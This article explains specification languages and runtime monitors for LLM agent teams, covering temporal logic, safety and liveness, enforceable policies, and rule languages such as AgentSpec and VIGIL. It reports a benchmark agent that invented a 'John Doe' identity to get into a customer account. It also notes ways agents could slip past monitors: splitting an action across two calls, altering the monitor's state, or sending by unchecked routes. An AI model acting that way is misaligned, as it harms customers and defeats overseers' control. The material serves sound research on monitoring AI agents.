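# Specification Languages for Monitoring Multi-Agent and Process-Based AI Systems

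## Traces, process graphs and monitors

A specification language is a notation for stating what a system must or must not do, precisely enough that a program can check it. Engineers have long used such languages for hardware, communication protocols and spacecraft software. More recently, researchers have applied them to agents built around large language models (LLMs), in which the model picks the next action, such as calling a tool, messaging another agent or editing a file. Some of these agents work alone and others in teams, and many follow a graph of steps that a developer laid out in advance.

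Exact rules are useful because fluent text is weak evidence that a plan is safe. A well-written plan can still have the agent fetch a customer's records before checking who is asking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what LLM agents do. The most common formal basis, used in 13 studies, was temporal logic, a family of languages for describing the order of events. Fifteen studies check a plan before the agent acts, eight check during the run, six check afterwards, and nine have no fixed time for checking. These counts are approximate because a repeat of the search in September 2026 found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

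### A team of coding agents

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a team of four agents that reviews changes to a program. The Orchestrator sends a patch (a proposed change) to the TestRunner, which runs the test suite, and to the Security agent, which looks for vulnerabilities. When a version of the patch is ready, the Orchestrator proposes it to the Committer, which decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

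The TestRunner and the Security agent work at the same time, and either may revise an earlier report. For example, the TestRunner may find a regression after the tests have passed, or the Security agent may report a vulnerable dependency in a patch it had cleared. The patch can also change after passing the tests, and the old result then doesn't justify merging the new version.

Bollig uses the team to introduce Causal Past Logic, a language for agents that learn of one another's actions only through messages. A human reviewer appears in the paper only as someone the Committer might ask when it has no clean test result. From here on, the reviewer is a permanent member of the team, who reads a summary of the patch and the findings and then approves or refuses. The team also sends messages to an outside agent, such as one that maintains a library the program depends on. The end of this section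 adds a list of ten requirements to the example.

### Events, traces and atomic propositions

An event is one recorded step of a run. In the code-review team, an event may be sending or receiving a message, taking a local action such as running a test, or choosing a branch of the workflow. The trace of a run is the sequence of its events. A short run might have this trace: the Orchestrator sends out the patch, the TestRunner reports a pass, the Security agent clears the patch, the reviewer approves, and the Committer merges.

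To check a rule against a trace, a program needs the events in a form it can compare with the rule. The usual form is a set of atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no statements about an event or a state, such as "this event is a merge". Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, fixes a finite set AP of such propositions and treats each event as the subset of AP that holds at that step. The possible events then form the set Σ = 2^AP, and a trace is a word over Σ in the way that an ordinary word is a string of letters. With AP = {pass, clear, approve, merge} there are 16 possible events, and the run above becomes

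∅ {pass} {clear} {approve} {merge}

The first event is empty because none of the four propositions describes sending a patch. The trace also omits which version the reviewer approved, when they approved it, and what the summary said. The choice of propositions therefore limits which rules a monitor can check, even before anyone writes a formula.

More is lost when an observer sees only some of the propositions. If *e* stands for an internal error that the log does not record, and *p* for an ordinary visible step, then the runs {p}{p, e}{p} and {p}{p}{p} leave the same log, and no program that reads only the log can tell them apart at that point. Whether the observer can detect the error later depends on the system. In one of Bollig's examples, a certain visible event occurs only after an error, so an observer who knows how the system works can infer the error from that event. In another,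 the visible events after an error are the same as those of a clean run, so the observer never learns that the error happened.

### Monitors and verdicts

A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and gives a verdict after each event: the property is satisfied, violated or still undecided. The third verdict is necessary because the monitor has only the beginning of the run, and the theory usually allows runs to go on forever. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) allows a monitor to report *satisfied* or *violated* only if no later event can change the verdict.

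Many monitors are very small machines. Bollig's lecture notes model them as Moore machines, which have a finite set of states, a starting state, a table giving the next state for each state and event, and an output for each state. With errors now visible, the property "no error ever occurs" needs only two states. The machine starts in a state that outputs *undecided* and stays there until the first error, which moves it permanently to a state that outputs *violated*.

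This machine can never report *satisfied*, however long the run goes without an error, because the next event might be one. A monitor with a description of the system sometimes can. Bollig considers a system that takes any number of ordinary steps, then performs exactly one of two special events, *r* or *e*, and afterwards takes only ordinary steps forever. A monitor with this description can report *satisfied* as soon as *r* occurs, because no error can follow. A monitor without it must keep reporting *undecided* after the same events. Classical runtime monitoring uses no such description and assumes that any event may follow any other.

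### Model checking and process graphs

Monitoring checks the run that is taking place. Model checking tests, without running the system, whether a property φ holds on every execution of a model S, written S ⊨ φ. If it does not, the model checker returns a counterexample, one possible run that breaks the property. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) describes the guarantees of runtime verification as weaker because a monitor covers only the part of the state space that the observed runs pass through.

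*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an email agent that classifies each message, passes it to an urgent or a normal handler, drafts a reply and sends it. A developer adds a drafting step on the normal path but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so the agent drafts a reply to every normal email but silently fails to send it. A check of the graph finds this mistake before the first email arrives and can print the path that leads to the dead end, while a check that operates only during runs misses it until a normal email arrives.

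Such a check requires a process graph, which is a directed graph of the states or steps a system can be in and the possible moves between them. The term has two senses that are easy to confuse.

In the first sense, the graph is a workflow graph, which a developer writes to determine which agent, tool or human acts next. Xavier and colleagues define it as a set of nodes and directed edges with one entry node and a set of exit nodes. Every node has a kind: a call to a language model, a tool, a router that chooses between branches, a human gate, or one of a few others. Edges also have kinds: direct, conditional, parallel and loop. In the LangGraph framework, developers add nodes and edges one by one. In CrewAI the graph follows from a list of tasks, in AutoGen from the order in which agents speak, and in Google ADK from the way agents are nested. The tool Agentproof extracts graphs from all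 four frameworks into a common format.

The second sense comes from process theory, the mathematical study of interacting systems, in which a process graph is a labelled transition system. This consists of a set of states, a set of labels, and a set of triples (p, a, q), each meaning that the system can move from state p to state q by performing the observable action a. Two triples may share p and a but differ in q, so the same action from the same state can lead to different states.

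In a workflow graph, each node is a step and a path is a list of steps. In a labelled transition system, the actions are on the edges, and a state stands for everything about the past that affects what can happen next. If the Committer can send a patch back to the TestRunner, for example, the workflow graph still has one Committer node, however often the run returns to it. A labelled transition system of the same team needs at least two states at that point if the Committer may merge only after an approval.

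How far to trust a result about a graph depends on how well the graph matches the system. Bollig distinguishes white boxes, where the model is accurate, from grey boxes, where it deliberately leaves some choices open, and black boxes, where no reliable model exists. A team of LLM agents does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because its workflow graph may be exact about who can act after whom, while the language model inside each node is close to a black box. Model checkers deal with this by treating every branch at a router as possible. This can cause false alarms, since the counterexample may be a run that the real system would never produce. Xavier and colleagues point out the opposite danger, that a result about a graph may no longer hold because some frameworks let agents join a team or change the transitions while the system is running.

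The two methods also work together. Bollig describes analyzing a model before the run to construct the monitor used during the run.

### Linear temporal logic

Most of the languages in later sections extend or restrict linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs. An LTL formula is true or false at a given event of a trace. It combines atomic propositions using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and temporal operators, which relate the current event to later or earlier ones.

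| Operator | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always | G | G ¬delete: from this event on, nobody deletes a file |
| eventually | F | F report: a report comes now or later |
| next | X | X alert: the very next event is an alert |
| until | U | testing U result: testing continues until there is a result, and a result does come |
| previously | Y | Y proposal: the event just before this one was a proposal |
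| once | P | P scan: a scan takes place at this event or took place earlier |
| since | S | ¬failed S passed: there has been a pass, and no failure after it |

Two of the seven operators, U and S, can be used to define some of the others. The formula φ U ψ holds at event k if ψ holds at some event j ≥ k and φ holds at every event from k up to, but not including, j. The past-time formula φ S ψ holds at k if ψ holds at some event j ≤ k and φ holds at every event after j, up to and including k. F ψ abbreviates *true* U ψ, and P ψ abbreviates *true* S ψ. G φ ("always φ") is equivalent to "not eventually not φ". Operators can also be nested. For example, G(failed → X alert) requires an alert at the event immediately after every failure.

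The *since* operator suits results that can lapse, and a test status is one. Suppose the TestRunner goes through the statuses *pending, passed, checking, failed, checking, passed*. At those six events the formula ¬failed S passed is false, true, true, false, false, true. A pass survives further checking, a failure cancels it, and more checking does not bring it back; only a new pass does. To compute these values a monitor does not have to store the history, because of an equivalence that Bollig uses in the monitor for the code-review team:

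φ S ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ))

The formula φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and the whole formula was true one event ago. Given the current values of φ and ψ, a monitor therefore needs to remember only one bit, the formula's previous value, however long the run. For a formula about the future, such as F report ("a report eventually occurs"), the monitor may have to wait for later events before it can decide whether the formula holds.

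### Ten requirements for the team

A manager might write down requirements like those below before letting the team work on real code. D adapts Bollig's rule for the Committer, and E corresponds to one of the checks in Agentproof. In C, a vulnerability counts as handled when the team has fixed it or the reviewer has closed it with a reason. The confidential finding in F might be a vulnerability that is not yet public.

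- (A) No merge without an earlier approval.
- (B) The approval concerns the merged version and is under 24 hours old.
- (C) The team eventually handles every reported vulnerability.
- (D) A merge rests on the latest results the Committer could have received.
- (E) From every step the workflow can still reach an exit.
- (F) A confidential finding does not affect what the team sends to an outside agent.
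- (G) The reviewer can prevent a merge whatever the agents do.
- (H) The Committer knows that the tests passed.
- (I) Fewer than one run in a hundred loses data.
- (J) The summary that the reviewer reads is not misleading.

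## Safety and liveness: what a monitor can detect or prevent

Requirement C, that the team eventually handles every reported vulnerability, fits on one line of linear temporal logic:

G(report → F handled)

Whenever a report comes in, a handling event must occur at that point in the trace or later. The formula is slightly looser than the requirement, because one handling event answers all earlier reports. Matching each report to its own fix requires a language with data values, discussed later. Even with C in this simple form, a monitor that reads the team's trace can never conclude that the team has met C or that it has broken C. By contrast, a monitor can catch a violation of a rule such as "nobody deletes a file".

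### Bad prefixes and live prefixes

Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties from liveness properties in 1977. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally, treating a run as an infinite sequence and a property P as the set of runs it allows.

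A finite trace u is a *bad prefix* for P if no infinite continuation of u belongs to P. P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P begins with a bad prefix. In symbols, with w[..i] for the first i events of w:

w ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that w[..i]v ∉ P for every infinite v

For example, ∅ {pass} {delete} is a bad prefix for G ¬delete. Restoring the file afterwards does not undo the violation, because the formula is about the deletion, not about which files exist. Alpern and Schneider require only that the bad thing happen at an identifiable point and that nothing later can remedy it.

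A liveness property P has no bad prefixes, meaning that every finite trace u has some infinite continuation v such that uv belongs to P. Termination is a liveness property, and so is guaranteed service, the rule that every request is eventually served. C has the same form as guaranteed service, with reports in place of requests.

Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. The formula *testing* U *result* requires testing to continue until there is a result, and requires a result to come eventually. A system that stops testing before any result breaks the rule at an identifiable point, but no single point marks the violation if it tests forever. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. In this example, the safety property is "no other event before the result" and the liveness property is "the result comes".

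Their proof uses topology, but the same construction works with prefixes. Let P̄ be the set of infinite traces that have no bad prefix for P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with every trace outside P̄. The only traces in L that also lie in P̄ are those in P, so P = P̄ ∩ L. To see that L is a liveness property, take any finite trace u. If some continuation of u is in P, it is also in L. If none is, then u is a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside P̄ and therefore in L.

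P̄ is the useful half for monitoring, because a monitor can establish a violation only once the trace contains a bad prefix, meaning that the run has left P̄. C has no bad prefixes, so its P̄ contains every possible trace and a monitor can never establish a violation of it.

### Three verdicts and no decision

The verdicts *satisfied*, *violated* and *undecided* have a standard definition for LTL, due to Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart. After a finite trace u, the verdict on a formula φ is

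- *satisfied* if uw satisfies φ for every infinite continuation w,
- *violated* if uw violates φ for every infinite continuation w,
- *undecided* if some continuations satisfy φ and others violate it.

They also showed how to compute the verdicts. A program builds two automata from φ, one that accepts the infinite traces satisfying φ and one that accepts those violating it. After each event, the program checks whether each automaton can still accept some continuation of the trace so far. The verdict is *violated* if the automaton for φ cannot, and *satisfied* if the automaton for violations cannot. Since there are finitely many combinations of states, the program can compute every verdict in advance and store the results in a Moore machine of the kind described earlier.

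For C the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take any finite trace u of the code-review team.

1. Continue u with one event {handled} and then with empty events forever. Every report in u now has a handling event after it, and no new report arrives. The infinite trace satisfies C, so the verdict after u cannot be *violated*.
2. Continue the same u with one event {report} and then with empty events forever. Nobody handles the last report. The infinite trace violates C, so the verdict after u cannot be *satisfied*.
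3. The verdict after u is therefore *undecided*. Since u was arbitrary, it is *undecided* after every finite trace.

The Moore machine for C has a single state and a single output, so its output is the same whether the team has left a report open for a month or has handled a thousand reports in a row. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) uses a rule of the same form as C, "every request is eventually followed by an answer", to show that some specifications are beyond runtime verification.

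Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks (2006) gave a test for when monitoring is worth starting. A property is monitorable if, after every finite trace, some finite continuation leads to a final verdict. C fails this test before the first event because its "eventually" is inside an "always", which lets each new report reopen the question. Liveness alone does not make a property unmonitorable. F report ("a report eventually comes") is also a liveness property, but it is monitorable because the verdict becomes *satisfied* as soon as a report arrives.

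Every safety property passes the test. After a finite trace u, if every continuation satisfies the property, the verdict is already *satisfied*. Otherwise, some continuation violates it. The violating trace has a bad prefix, so a monitor that reads far enough along that trace will reach *violated*.

Passing the test is a weak guarantee, though. Suppose a manager joins C to a ban on deletions, G(report → F handled) ∧ G ¬delete. The combined rule is monitorable, since at any moment a deletion could produce the verdict *violated*. Its monitor will catch deletions but never a neglected report. Aceto and colleagues therefore distinguish stronger guarantees. One is partial monitorability, which requires a monitor that never gives a wrong verdict and catches either all violations or all satisfactions. The combined rule does not meet this requirement, because its monitor misses neglected reports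 and cannot confirm that a run obeys the rule. Their strongest guarantee requires a correct final verdict on every run, and few rules qualify. One that does is "a scan takes place within the first three events", because the first three events always settle whether it holds.

### Ending the run or setting a deadline

The argument about C depends on there always being a next event, but a code review normally ends. LTLf has the same formulas as LTL, but they are interpreted over finite traces, so F handled is true at an event only if handling occurs at that event or later, before the trace ends. The complete trace {report}{handled}∅ satisfies C, and {report}{handled}{report} violates it. Dantas and colleagues use this interpretation to define a safe plan, where a plan is a finite sequence of actions. It works well for a plan that an agent has written out in full.

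During a run the gain is smaller. Until the trace ends, a handling event or a new report could still arrive, so the verdict stays *undecided*. AgentLTL, a rule language for agents covered in the next section, defers its "eventually" rules for this reason. The manager can learn from the final verdict which reports the team left open, but by then the agents have stopped working on them.

The manager could instead have the team record an event *close* and forbid closing while a report is open:

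G(close → ¬(¬handled S (report ∧ ¬handled)))

The part inside the outer negation is true when a report has occurred and no handling event has followed it. The formula expresses a safety property, but the agents can avoid violating it by never closing the review.

A deadline removes that way out. If the team must handle a report at the event where it arrives or at one of the three events after that, the rule is

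G(report → (handled ∨ X handled ∨ XX handled ∨ XXX handled))

Now {report}∅∅∅ is a bad prefix, and the monitor gives the verdict *violated* at the fourth event. It can never give *satisfied*, because another report may always come. Every infinite run that meets the deadline also satisfies C, but a fix at the fifth event satisfies C and breaks the deadline. Someone has to choose the number of events to allow, and a poor choice either flags teams that are working normally or leaves vulnerabilities open for too long. Metric operators, covered later, express such limits in hours without long rows of X.

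One can still try to prove C in its original form before the run. Alpern and Schneider note that safety and liveness require different proofs. A safety proof relies on a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while a liveness proof relies on a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Suppose the workflow allows five attempts to repair a vulnerability and then passes the report to the human reviewer, who closes it with a reason. The number of attempts left falls from five to zero, so the agents cannot pass the patch back and forth forever, and C holds provided that each attempt finishes and the reviewer answers. Without the limit, a model checker that treats every branch as possible will return a run in which the agents do so.

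### Monitors that can only stop a run

To prevent a violation rather than only detect it, a monitor must see an action before it takes effect and be able to intervene. The simplest intervention is to halt the run. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what a monitor can enforce this way. The monitors it considers see the steps of one execution and terminate the program when it is about to break the policy. They have no information about what the program might do next or might have done instead. Firewalls and operating system access checks belong to this class. Schneider's argument has three premises, in which σ stands for any execution, τ for a finite one, and P̂ for the monitor's yes-or-no test of whether an execution is acceptable.

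1. *The monitor judges each execution separately.* A program obeys the policy exactly when P̂(σ) holds for each of its executions σ. This already excludes policies that compare executions, among them restrictions on information flow.
2. *The monitor cannot wait for a recovery.* If τ is unacceptable, then so is every continuation of it: ¬P̂(τ) ⇒ ¬P̂(τσ) for all σ. The program might stop immediately after τ. A monitor that let τ pass in the hope of something better would then have allowed a violation.
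3. *The monitor rejects after finitely many steps.* If σ is unacceptable, then some finite beginning of it already is: ¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ¬P̂(σ[..i]) for some i.

Together, these mean that every unacceptable execution has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property. A monitor that can only halt a run can therefore enforce only safety properties.

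C conflicts with the premise about recovery. If the run stopped just after a report, the report would stay open forever, so a monitor enforcing C would have to treat that moment as a violation and halt the run just before it. The Security agent could then never report anything. Schneider's example is a seller who must serve each customer who has paid. After a payment, a halting monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except serving the customer, but it cannot make the seller serve, because the seller may stop acting.

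Schneider writes enforceable policies as security automata. The automaton for "send nothing after reading a file" has two states, one for before the program reads a file and one for after. Reading a file moves the automaton to the second state, which has no transition for sending. Before each step of the program, the monitor checks for a matching transition from the current state. If there is one, it allows the step and updates the state. Otherwise, it terminates the program.

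The guarantee depends on conditions outside the automaton. The program must not be able to alter the automaton's state, which matters for coding agents with permission to edit files. The definition of "send" must also cover every way of sending. Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the program, and an agent with command-line access has many ways to send.

There are also safety properties that a halting monitor cannot enforce. Schneider considers the rule that nobody waits for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This rule has bad prefixes, since a wait that has exceeded the limit cannot become shorter. But time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program, so halting cannot prevent the violation. If the limit is in execution steps, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps. In the code-review team's case, a monitor could enforce the three-event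 deadline by stopping the run just before the deadline passes, but the vulnerability would still be there.

Basin (2012) refined Schneider's setting by distinguishing events that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor can prevent a violation only if it controls the event that completes it. It can therefore enforce "merge nothing more than 24 hours after its approval" by blocking late merges, but it can't enforce "handle every report within 24 hours", because the violation occurs when time runs out and the monitor can't stop time from passing.

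### Monitors that insert or withhold actions

Real monitors often do more than halt a program. They may ask for confirmation, write a log entry or replace a request. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that Schneider's limit does not apply to all such monitors. They model the stronger monitors as *edit automata*, which can insert actions on the program's behalf and suppress actions the program attempts. A *truncation automaton* can only accept an action or halt the program.

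Once monitors can change a run, "enforce" needs a definition. Without one, a monitor could be said to enforce any rule about file access by replacing every run with an empty one. Ligatti and colleagues impose two conditions. *Soundness* requires the run that the outside world observes to obey the property. *Transparency* requires the monitor to output a run that already obeys the property unchanged, or at least in an equivalent form. A monitor that stops every run immediately is sound for most safety rules but not transparent.

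Under these conditions, edit automata can enforce every reasonable *infinite renewal property*. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable, so the run may break the rule temporarily if it always returns to an acceptable state. Ligatti and colleagues show that this class contains every safety property, some liveness properties, and some properties that are neither.

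C, in the loose form where one handling event answers all earlier reports, belongs to this class. An edit automaton can enforce it by withholding a report and everything after it until a handling event arrives, then releasing the whole batch. If no handling event arrives, the automaton releases only the events before the report, and those satisfy C. This gets around the premise about recovery because nobody outside sees the run while it is in an unacceptable state.

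This method is nearly useless for managing a software team. The reviewer would learn of a vulnerability only after someone had fixed it. An agent that runs a test also needs the result before it can choose its next action, so a monitor that withholds the test stops the work. If each report needs its own fix, the method can fail even in theory. When a new report always arrives before the team has closed the previous one, at least one report is always open, so the monitor withholds everything forever even though the team fixes each report in turn.

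Insertion has a similar problem, because the monitor could add the event {handled}, making the formula true but leaving the vulnerability in the code. To enforce what the manager meant, the monitor would have to repair the patch. It can usefully insert a reminder or a message to the reviewer, but then C depends on how the reviewer responds.

Enforcement also raises engineering problems. The general theory allows edit automata with infinitely many states. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) uses finite ones, which can enforce only some of the properties that a finite-state machine can recognise. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) cites Bielova's complaint that the theory does not separate the specification from the monitor, so whoever writes the rule must also design the monitor that enforces it.

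The options for C are therefore a proof about the workflow, a verdict at the end of the review, or a deadline that someone has to choose, and none of these forces the agents to fix anything.

### Blocked actions and completed tasks

Soundness and transparency put few limits on what a program does after the monitor blocks an action that would have broken the rule. The program may find an acceptable way to finish the task, give up, or break a rule that the monitor does not check. Experiments are needed to find out which of these LLM agents do. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports one on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop under written policies, using tools that change a database.

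The experiments used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the baseline, the model calls tools directly. In *Triad*, the same model plays three roles in turn: a planner, an actor that proposes the next step, and a verifier that approves or rejects the proposal. *Triad-Safety* adds the written policy to the verifier's instructions. After a rejection the actor may try again, but the third proposal in a turn goes through even if the verifier rejects it. Each model ran 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks three times in every arrangement, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

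An episode succeeds if the database ends in the right state. It is unsafe if the agent changes data before verifying the customer's identity, makes an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit consent, or uses an identifier that it made up. A script checked the logs for these violations. Sah and colleagues then counted the safe successes, episodes that succeed without any violation.

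| Model and domain | Success, baseline | Safe success, baseline | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was below 5% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, domain and arrangement. The exception was GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks under plain Triad, with 5.3%. Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. Dantas and colleagues combine these findings in their survey, reporting that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings.

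The pairing is accurate, but the 94% comes from one model in one domain. Safe success was also near zero *without* a verifier, and adding one did not lower it in any of the eight comparisons with the baseline. The table therefore does not support the survey's summary of the claim, "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the rate of safe success. The verifier did increase the number of model calls by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and the number of tokens by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

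In the study's clearest case of an agent inventing credentials, the agent was running in the baseline, where nothing was blocking it. A customer wanted a new delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for a "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, got into an account, and completed the task. The survey also suggests that agents invent credentials because the verifier has blocked the legitimate path, but that doesn't explain this case. Made-up identifiers account for over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop. The verifier was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer, so it had no grounds to reject a search under a false name.

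Blocking could work when the verifier checked for the right thing. In one airline episode, the agent tried to change a booking before verifying the customer's identity. The verifier rejected the call, and the agent asked for a passport number or an email address and ZIP code. The agent then finished the task safely. Letting the third proposal through made little difference to the totals because only 28 episodes reached that point. Sah and colleagues proposed but did not test a fixed check that every identifier in a tool call has appeared earlier in the session. This rule is a safety property that a program can enforce without relying on a language model's judgment.

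Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade of certainty because it rests on a single, unreplicated study of one benchmark. Both models are also small. Agent-C, another system the survey describes, had a different result on airline and shop tasks. When the model is about to produce a forbidden tool call, Agent-C steers it to a permitted one during generation, so it works more like an edit automaton than a monitor that halts the agent. For GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task utility rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. GPT-5 is much stronger than the two models in the verifier study, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing an action instead of rejecting it.

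## Rules about the order of actions

Requirement A forbids any merge without an earlier approval. To check it, a monitor must record whether an approval has occurred, whereas it can check a ban on deleting files without any record of earlier actions. The rule languages that researchers have built for tool-using agents differ mainly in how they keep track of earlier actions.

### Rules about the current call

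Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. Their first example guards a bank transfer:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger, which activates the rule, may be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. The check is a list of predicates, which developers write as Python functions. If all are true, the monitor carries out the enforcement. It can ask the user, have the language model re-examine its plan, run a predefined action or stop the agent. In this example, the user must confirm any transfer to someone outside the family.

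If the enforcement were *stop*, the rule would amount to G(transfer → family). The only temporal operator is G, so the monitor can check each event separately and then discard it. Many useful rules have this form, such as "no destructive shell commands" or "no driving above 30 km/h in fog".

A check that reads only the pending call cannot enforce Requirement A. The traces {approve}{merge} and ∅{merge} end with the same event, so the check must treat both merges alike, either blocking the approved one or allowing the unapproved one.

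AgentSpec's grammar has no temporal operators, but its formal definition gives each predicate the agent's whole trajectory so far. A developer could therefore write a Python function that searches the trajectory for an approval, but anyone reading the AgentSpec rule would see only the function's name, not the ordering rule inside it.

Without such a function, an agent can avoid a rule by spreading an action over two calls. One of the paper's rules flags programs that fetch a page from an untrusted website and also print or write something. The rule's two predicates read only the source code of the pending program, so they would miss an agent that fetched the page in one call and printed it in the next.

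Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers, acting as the user, judged 58 of those harmless and let them run. The paper claims that AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases. The counts give 79%, or 91% without two categories whose programs did not contain the flaw that the instructions asked for.

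The rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous tasks in all ten categories, while its completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds, while the coding agent ran for an average of 25 seconds and the robot for 10 seconds.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, the paper reports that 95.56% of risky cases were caught, but it also calls this figure precision and gives a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the result is hard to interpret. One faulty rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant, and another protected only the sensitive files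 that had appeared in the model's examples.

### Precedence, response and absence

Many ordering rules follow one of a few patterns. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of these patterns in 1999 for people who verify finite-state systems. In 2007 Maja Pesic, Helen Schonenberg and Wil van der Aalst presented Declare, a language that describes business processes with constraints of this kind. A workflow graph lists the paths a process may take. A Declare model instead permits any order of work that breaks none of its constraints, so it suits agents that choose their own next step.

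Both works influenced the languages for LLM agents. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, name Declare as the direct motivation for their language, while Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, draw on the 1999 catalogue. Three patterns matter most for the code-review team:

| Pattern | Rule | Formula | Earliest point at which a violation is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | Nobody deletes a file | G ¬delete | the deletion |
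| Precedence | No merge without an earlier approval | G(merge → Y P approve) | the merge |
| Response | The team handles every report | G(report → F handled) | the end of the run |

### Requirement A as an automaton

In the formula for A, the Y in front of P approve excludes the current event, so an approval recorded in the same event as a merge does not count as earlier. If the first event of a trace is a merge, the formula is false there because no event precedes it.

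To turn the formula into a monitor, a program uses the same trick as for the *since* operator:

P approve ≡ approve ∨ Y P approve

The monitor again needs only one bit, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 at the first approval. At each event, the monitor checks whether a merge is taking place while the bit is 0, then updates the bit. The bit's two values correspond to the states *waiting* and *approved*, and a third state, *violated*, records that the rule has been broken.

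| State | Next state if the event includes a merge | Next state if it includes an approval but no merge | Next state otherwise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | violated | approved | waiting | undecided |
| approved | approved | approved | approved | satisfied |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The same method works for longer formulas about the past. Each past operator adds at most one bit, so a monitor for *k* operators needs at most 2^*k* states, plus the violation state.

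Below, the automaton runs on the compliant trace from the first section and on one in which the approval comes too late.

| Step | Compliant trace | State afterwards | Violating trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | waiting | ∅ | waiting |
| 2 | {pass} | waiting | {pass} | waiting |
| 3 | {clear} | waiting | {clear} | waiting |
| 4 | {approve} | approved | {merge} | violated |
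| 5 | {merge} | approved | {approve} | violated |

The late approval does not undo the violation, because {merge} at step 4 completes a bad prefix. If the monitor detects the merge before it takes effect, it can block the merge, so A is enforceable as well as monitorable.

The verdict *satisfied* in the middle row reveals how little A requires. After a single approval, no later merge can break the rule, even if the reviewer has never seen the patch. A manager who wants a fresh approval for every merge could write

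G(merge → Y(¬merge S approve))

If each event records one action, the automaton changes in only two places. A merge in the *approved* state now leads back to *waiting*, and the verdict in *approved* becomes *undecided*. But the formula still cannot express requirement B, which ties the approval to a particular version of the patch and so needs data values.

### Rules about the next few events

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) adapts the temporal assertions that engineers use to test hardware designs. Its Python package, Oroboro, checks each assertion from every event onwards. The expression `a + b` requires *a* at one event and *b* at the next, while `a >> b` requires *b* at the next event only if *a* holds now. The paper applies the package to a small demonstration system in which a Weather agent hands greetings to a Greeting agent:

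`xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather`

After a transfer to the Greeting agent, the next tool call must say hello and the one after must return control to the Weather agent. This works well for handovers with a fixed sequence of steps, but not for A, because Oroboro's repetition operator needs an upper limit and the team may wait longer than any chosen limit between approval and merge. As with AgentSpec, a developer would need a Python predicate that keeps its own record of approvals.

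The test repeated one two-line conversation ten times with each set of models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, no assertion failed. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 in the Greeting and Farewell agents, three of the ten runs failed. In the failure shown in the paper, the Greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself instead of to the Weather agent. The assertions detected this without interpreting the text. But the conversation contained no farewell, so the rule for the Farewell agent had little or nothing to check.

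### Searching the whole trace

VIGIL enforces the written rules that come with *skills*, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools for agents. It has fixed forms for precedence, response, absence and a few other patterns, such as a response within a given number of events. In VIGIL's notation, A is prec(merge, approve), where the first argument is the action that needs permission.

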